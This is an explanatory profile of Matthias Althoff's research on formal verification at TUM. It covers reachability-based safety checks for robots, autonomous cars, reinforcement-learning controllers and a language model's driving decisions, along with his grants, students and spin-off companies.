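The software predicts where a person could be by computing the body's reachable space in two ways. One uses limits on the angles, speeds and accelerations of the arm's joints, and the other uses limits on how fast points on the body can move through space. If a hand can move at 2 m/s at most, then after a tenth of a second it is within 20 cm of where it was, plus the measurement error. Each result contains every possible movement, so the robot may go ahead if either one shows no collision. The first computation typically took 124 microseconds and the second took 4, and the researchers found 500 updates per second practical.

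The researchers checked their limits on human movement against a motion-capture database from Carnegie Mellon, leaving out sports, dance and acrobatics on the grounds that factories forbid them. All the remaining movements, including stumbling, stayed inside the predicted space. When the researchers halved the speed and acceleration limits, some movements fell outside it, so the original limits were not far too loose.

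In the user study, 30 people aged 22 to 30 fetched jigsaw pieces from the robot's workspace and assembled the puzzle on a table outside it. Each did this twelve times over three sessions. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either the self-verifying robot or one that followed a common industrial rule of stopping whenever a person entered a fixed zone around it. Both versions assumed a top human speed of 2 m/s.

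The self-verifying robot stood idle 36% less, but the people didn't finish their puzzles any faster. In its press release *Safe, low-cost, modular, self-programming robots*, TUM wrongly claimed that the robots "take 36 percent less time to complete their tasks". The robot had no task to finish; it repeated set movements until the person was done. Less idle time would probably mean more output in a factory, but the study didn't measure output. It also used the same assembled robot throughout, so it tested the safety check but not the modules.

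In simulation, a combination of modules chosen by the software completed one pick-and-place task in 2.23 seconds and used 10.0 joules, while an industrial KUKA arm took 2.17 seconds and used 18.6 joules. In another task, only the modular robots got around the obstacle. That comparison is less convincing, because all the robots had to use one simple type of trajectory, and a better planner might have found a way around for the others.

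### Just-in-time verification

The European Research Council awarded Althoff a Consolidator Grant, a personal grant for mid-career researchers, in its 2018 call. According to CORDIS, TUM received 1,999,075 euros from the grant for the project *Just-in-time Self-Verification of Autonomous Systems* (justITSELF), which ended on 30 June 2024.

The basic scheme was the one Althoff had published with Dolan in 2014. Its weakness was that the software discarded some safe plans in order to finish quickly. In the final report, CORDIS's *Just-in-time Self-Verification of Autonomous Systems*, he describes five additions.

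The first is "anytime" verification, on which he had already published with Felix Gruber in 2018. The software starts with a crude model of another vehicle, which quickly gives a valid but large set, then uses finer models while time remains. Each set contains everything the vehicle can do, so their overlap does too. If one model puts a vehicle between 10 and 40 m ahead and another puts it between 25 and 60 m ahead, it must be between 25 and 40 m ahead. If time runs out after the first model, the car can still use that model's set, although it may have to drive more cautiously.

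Next, the software reuses old results. If it has computed everything another vehicle could do in the next 5 seconds, and new sensor data arrive a tenth of a second later, the old sets still cover the first 4.9 seconds of the new period. The software only has to compute the last tenth of a second, and it can use the rest of its time to shrink the old sets with the new measurements.

The third addition deals with road users who suddenly appear. A joint model of everyone on the road would be too large to compute with, and nobody knows how strangers will react to each other. Althoff therefore allows every interaction except those that are physically impossible. For example, he allows either of two cars to take a gap first, but excludes cases where both occupy it at once.

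Fourth, a plan that narrowly fails the check no longer has to be discarded. Planning and verification alternate, so the software can change the part that causes the problem. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) includes a test of such a repair on a real car. The ordinary planner did not account for a stop line because it had no formalised traffic rules. The repair software corrected the trajectory, and the car stopped just before the line for about 5 seconds.

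The last change is to the models. Althoff's group looks for a range of values that can reproduce all the measurements, whereas engineers usually fit a single best value. If a car brakes at 7.6, 7.9 and 8.1 m/s² in three tests, engineers might use 7.9. The group would use 7.6 to 8.1 and compute reachable sets that allow for every value in that range. Althoff and Dolan had earlier proposed widening the bounds, and this method does so more systematically. It has the same limit, because a later test could still fall outside the range, for example at 7.4.

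Althoff slightly overstates what was new. He writes that earlier prototypes of online verification existed only for "discrete stochastic systems", although he and Dolan had used their 2014 method to verify a nonlinear model of a moving Cadillac. His claim makes sense only if it refers to methods that give a quick first answer and refine it later, which the 2014 method did not do.

### EDGAR, and the promises about cost and liability

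The project's main test car was EDGAR (Excellent Driving Garching), a Volkswagen Multivan that several TUM groups share. Althoff led the funding proposal for it. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with ten cameras, four laser scanners and six radars, and a detailed "digital twin" that reproduces its driving behaviour, sensors and internal network. Developers can test software on the twin before running it on the car. The researchers have published the twin's parameters, so groups without such a car can use them too.

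Althoff reports that his group demonstrated just-in-time verification on EDGAR and on a real robot working near people. That shows the method can run on actual machines. His summary on CORDIS doesn't give distances driven, the rate of rejected plans or a comparison with a car without verification, so it doesn't show how much safer or more hesitant the method makes a car in ordinary traffic.

The grant proposal went well beyond such demonstrations, promising that just-in-time verification would "substantially cut development costs" and "reduce or even eliminate certain liability claims". Althoff repeats both claims in the final report, almost word for word but in the present tense, without a cost figure or a legal opinion. Savings are plausible if a manufacturer can certify one verification program instead of testing every new version of a planner, but the estimate from R.U. Robots suggests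 that certification is expensive. A verified plan and a record of the drive could help a manufacturer facing a liability claim show that its car obeyed the rules, but they would help much less if the car hit somebody its sensors had missed.

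## Students, companies and present position, up to December 2026

Althoff returned to Munich in 2013 for the post he still holds, though now at a higher rank. TUM's research portal lists his unit as an associate professorship, TUM's permanent rank below full professor. There is no sign of a further promotion.

Althoff holds a professorship (*Professur*), which in Germany is usually smaller than a chair (*Lehrstuhl*), a unit with its own staff and budget, traditionally under a full professor. A professorship often belongs to a chair for administrative purposes, but its holder can still lead a group, win grants and supervise doctorates. His group's TUM website still used the title *Professorship of Cyber Physical Systems* in August 2026, while the DFG lists his projects under the Chair of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Real-Time Systems. He is also a principal investigator at the Munich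 Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which connects researchers at TUM and LMU Munich.

Althoff's group is large for a professorship. As of July 2025, TUM's *Members* page lists 26 research associates and 45 former members. About ten years earlier, Althoff had nine doctoral students. Four of the 26 research associates also co-founded the robotics company Sitegeist.

### Former students

Christian Pek did his doctorate while working at BMW. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), he developed a safety layer that checks the output of any trajectory planner and provides a fail-safe trajectory when a plan fails the check. This trajectory can end in any state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as following another vehicle at a sufficient distance, whereas the backup manoeuvre in Althoff and Dolan's 2014 scheme always ended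 with the car at a standstill.

Pek tested the layer in over a hundred runs with a BMW 7-series, using simulated vehicles and pedestrians for the dangerous encounters. He tried planners designed to ignore other road users, and the car still carried out only safe trajectories. Markus Koschi, another doctoral student, worked on predicting everything that other road users could legally do. Pek, Koschi, Stefanie Manzinger and Althoff published the combined method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. TUM (2020) quoted Althoff as saying that simulations had shown no "loss of performance in terms of driving behavior".

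The more recent theses listed in MCML's *Research Group Matthias Althoff* apply formal methods to machine learning and modular robots. Hanna Krasowski's thesis, from July 2024, is about teaching autonomous vehicles to meet complex safety rules. She also worked on ships, which have their own traffic rules. Jonathan Külz finished his thesis in April 2026. It is about choosing the best combination of robot modules for a given task, a question that came out of the IMPROV work.

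Tobias Ladner's thesis, from March 2026, is about verifying neural networks. A network mostly alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function to each number. Zonotopes handle the multiplication exactly, but not the nonlinear function. One common function keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input x lies between −1 and 3, a zonotope can enclose the result in the band between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The band contains negative outputs that never occur, and this excess grows from layer to layer. Splitting the input range at zero makes the result exact, but splitting everywhere would take far too long. Ladner and Althoff therefore used sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly one quantity affects another, to decide automatically where a finer computation was worthwhile.

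At least two of Althoff's former doctoral students have become professors at TUM. Amr Alanwar, who finished in 2020, is an assistant professor at its Heilbronn campus, according to b2match's *Amr Alanwar*. Niklas Kochdumper finished in 2022, held posts at Stony Brook, Paris and Ingolstadt, and returned as an assistant professor in February 2026, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*. He and Althoff had developed a more compact form of the curved sets from Althoff's 2013 paper.

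In July 2024, TUM's student councils gave Althoff and his team a TeachInfAward for the best elective course of the winter semester 2023/24, "Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems" (MCML, *Matthias Althoff and Team Receive TeachInfAward*, 2024). This is his most recent award on record. TUM's official profile still lists only the 2009 poster prize and the prize for the phase-locked loop paper.

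### Provably safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that score better. This often works well where the dynamics are complicated, but the trained controller has no guarantee, and trial and error is unacceptable on a public road.

Althoff's group puts a check between the controller and the machine. For each proposed action, the software computes the reachable set and accepts the action only if every state in it is safe. A state counts as safe only if the system can remain safe from there on. The controller can be opaque, much as in Althoff's earlier safety-net idea. The group handles unsafe proposals by replacement, projection or masking.

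Suppose a car's controller can choose any acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s², but only −8 to −2 is currently safe, and the controller proposes 1. Replacement discards the proposal and carries out a verified backup, such as braking at −8. Projection takes the nearest safe value, −2. Masking limits the controller to safe actions from the start. One form of it, the ray mask, shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the safe range, which is −5 here. The proposal 1 lies six sevenths of the way from −5 to the upper limit of 2, so it becomes the value six sevenths of the way from −5 to −2, about −2.4. The ray mask also changes proposals that were already safe, so −3 becomes about −4.1.

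Training with the safeguard in place is better, because without it the controller may learn to rely on unsafe actions and perform badly once the safeguard blocks them. But Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a safeguard can also interfere with learning.

They used simulators that can calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the reward. Most reinforcement learning estimates this from many trials. With projection, proposals of 1 and 1.5 in the car example both become −2. A small change in the proposal has no effect on the reward, so the calculation gives no direction for improving the controller. Walter and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, which pulls proposals back towards the safe range.

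They tested the safeguards on three tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply. They did ten training runs for each task, with different random seeds. The table shows the average final scores for the gradient-based learning method with the safeguards in their original form. Scores closer to zero are better.

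| Task | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Household energy | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

In the quadrotor task, both safeguards made the result worse, but projection with the added penalty matched unsafeguarded training. In the energy task, the ray mask improved the result a lot, but an older learning method that relies on trials did even better, reaching −1,843 with the same mask.

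Walter and colleagues conclude that safeguarded training need not reduce performance. That holds for the best safeguard in each of the three tasks, but none was best in all three, so users would have to try several. The averages also leave out runs that never converged. With plain projection, two of the ten pendulum runs got stuck, compared with one run without a safeguard. However, the researchers had tuned the learning settings only for training without safeguards, which put the safeguards at a disadvantage.

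The clearer drawback is computing time. In the pendulum task, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues expect custom software to shorten these times. All three tasks were simulations, so the study does not show how the trained controllers would behave on real machines.

### Checking a language model's driving decisions

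*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applied the same kind of check to a large language model. The software describes the traffic scene in words, and the model ranks its three preferred actions. Each action combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right), giving at most twelve combinations. SanDRA translates each action into a logical formula and can add formalised traffic rules. It then computes the states the car could reach while carrying out the action and removes those that collide with the predicted positions of other traffic. If no states remain at some moment, it rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

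In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggested three options: accelerating into the right lane, moving there at constant speed, or slowing down in the current lane. The first two would have led to a collision. The third passed the collision check but failed once the traffic rules were included, because the car was already too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which German rules forbid without good reason. The car therefore followed its fail-safe trajectory to a standstill.

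"Verified" is a weaker claim here than it is for a finished trajectory, because the computed set is an over-approximation. An empty set proves that an action can't be carried out safely, but there may be no safe trajectory even when the set is non-empty. A planner still has to find a trajectory inside the set. The guarantee comes from the fail-safe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel.

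In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of cases on average. The test was fairly lenient because it used the other vehicles' recorded movements instead of all the movements they could have made. It also left out the traffic rules, which many of the recorded human drivers broke.

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, far too long for an emergency, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. A small Qwen3 model on a local computer needed 0.67 seconds. Checking all twelve combinations would have been faster than waiting for either model, so the language model's value has to lie in choosing sensibly among the safe actions, for instance by following a passenger's wishes.

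Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model but without a formal check. They used a simulated motorway with three traffic settings and 30 six-second runs in each. In the heaviest traffic, DiLu avoided a collision in 53.3% of runs, compared with 73.3% for SanDRA when it assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed and ignored the traffic rules. In the lightest traffic, this version of SanDRA did worse than DiLu, at 83.3% against 93.3%. When SanDRA allowed for everything the other vehicles could do, it had no collisions in any setting.

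Obeying the traffic rules made the car slower. In the lightest traffic, adding them to the full prediction reduced the average distance driven from 113.6 m to 85.6 m and raised the share of time steps spent on fail-safe braking from 3.8% to 25.9%. Part of this effect comes from the simulator, which usually starts the car too close to the vehicle in front. Lin and colleagues left trials on a real car for later.

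### Recent partners and grants

Some of Althoff's recent work replaces absolute bounds with statistical ones. In 2025 he published a paper on "zono-conformal prediction" with Laura Lützow, Michael Eichelbeck and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University. Conformal prediction, in its basic form, sets aside some data, measures how far the predictions miss, and adds a margin that covers, say, 95% of the misses. New values from the same source should then fall within the margin about 95% of the time. The paper uses zonotopes for the margins. If two quantities tend to be too high together, a slanted zonotope can cover the errors more tightly than a box.

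This partly addresses the weakness of bounds taken from test drives. But the probability holds only while new data resemble the old, so a change in weather or road surface could invalidate it.

Murat Arcak, a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a paper on reinforcement learning for ships with Althoff, Krasowski and two other researchers, dated July 2026. Their method searches for situations in which the controller breaks its rules and uses them for training. André Platzer, who works on logic for hybrid systems at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, leads two current projects with Althoff on the consistency of models. Alexander Pretschner co-leads one of them. Both projects belong to a DFG collaborative research centre.

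In early 2026, the DFG also listed six current grants for which Althoff was the sole applicant. Their subjects are:

- test cases for autonomous vehicles
- quickly installed automation for production
- safe human-robot interaction
- controllers with formal guarantees
- set representations such as zonotopes
- motion planning that takes traffic rules into account

A seventh, with Christoph Hartmann and Wolfram Volk, deals with models of metal stamping. The group was still hiring in March 2026, when it advertised a *PhD/Postdoc Position for Safe Data-Driven Identification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) at TUM. Identification here means building a model from measurements, and every guarantee depends on that model.

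### RobCo and Sitegeist

Three former group members, Roman Hölzl, Constantin Dresel and Paul Maroldt, founded the robotics company RobCo in 2020. They met in TUM's doctoral programme in 2019 and ran a practical robotics course together, according to Eifling's profile *The Freestyle Skier Designing Germany’s Robotic Workforce*, published by the RobCo investor Sequoia. Eifling describes the company as a continuation of their lab work.

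RobCo rents out modular robot arms, mostly to small and medium-sized manufacturers, for 2,000 to 4,000 euros a month. Its idea of rebuilding a robot from modules for each job is close to that of IMPROV. But Eifling doesn't mention formal verification, so it is unclear how much of the group's safety method went into the product.

RobCo says it raised 100 million dollars at the start of 2026. Munich Startup's *News & Podcast* reported that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in October. TUM's *RobCo* (2026) counts it as the university's 24th "unicorn". TUM names only the three former doctoral students as founders.

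Althoff has closer ties to Sitegeist, a company founded in 2025 that builds robots for repairing concrete and was called Aiina Robotics until September of that year. Workers now remove damaged concrete with water at a pressure of 3,000 bar, for only half an hour at a time. In an interview with Duran (2025), in *Aiina*, the co-founder Julian Hoffmann said the company began with his bachelor's thesis under Althoff. He said its safety technology, meant to let people work beside the robots, came from the TUM chair; some of the methods come from Althoff's justITSELF project. At the time, he hoped to have a working product on construction sites within a year.

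In February 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that Sitegeist had raised 4 million euros in its first funding round. Accounts differ on whether Althoff is a founder. The article names Lena-Marie Pätzmann, Claus Carste, Hoffmann and Nicola Kolb as the founders and mentions Althoff only as head of the institute the company came from. Hoffmann named the same four and said Althoff had "accompanied" them through the spin-off. But MCML's *Matthias Althoff Featured in Handelsblatt* (2026) calls him a co-founder.

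The first version seems more likely because it matches one founder's own account. MCML may be using the word loosely for a professor who helped set up the company, or Althoff may have a formal stake that the other accounts don't mention.

### What he says about safety in public

Althoff's best-known argument is that testing alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe. In *Looking into the Future* (2022), an article in TUM's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, he said such a car would have to drive about 440 million km to show with 95% certainty that it was as reliable as a human driver.

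He didn't explain the figure there, but it matches a simple calculation. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. At the American rate of roughly 0.68 deaths per 100 million km, n is about 440 million km. The car would have to drive that far without a fatal crash, and might have to start again after a major change to its software.

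The argument is sound as far as it goes, though verification needs tests too.

In the same article he said, "We always have an emergency maneuver to hand". The magazine's introduction describes making autonomous vehicles "up to 100 % safe", which is more than the method guarantees. His own public statements can also sound broader than his papers. In MCML's research film *Autonomous Driving* (2025), he said there are "infinitely many possible actions" and that his group checks the car's own actions against all of them. The check covers all the actions that the model allows, but not everything that can happen on a road.

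Althoff also said in the film that AI "by itself doesn't change the world" but can change people's lives once it is part of everyday things such as vehicles. His public comments on AI safety are about such machines. He has not commented on record on AI regulation or the risks of more advanced AI.
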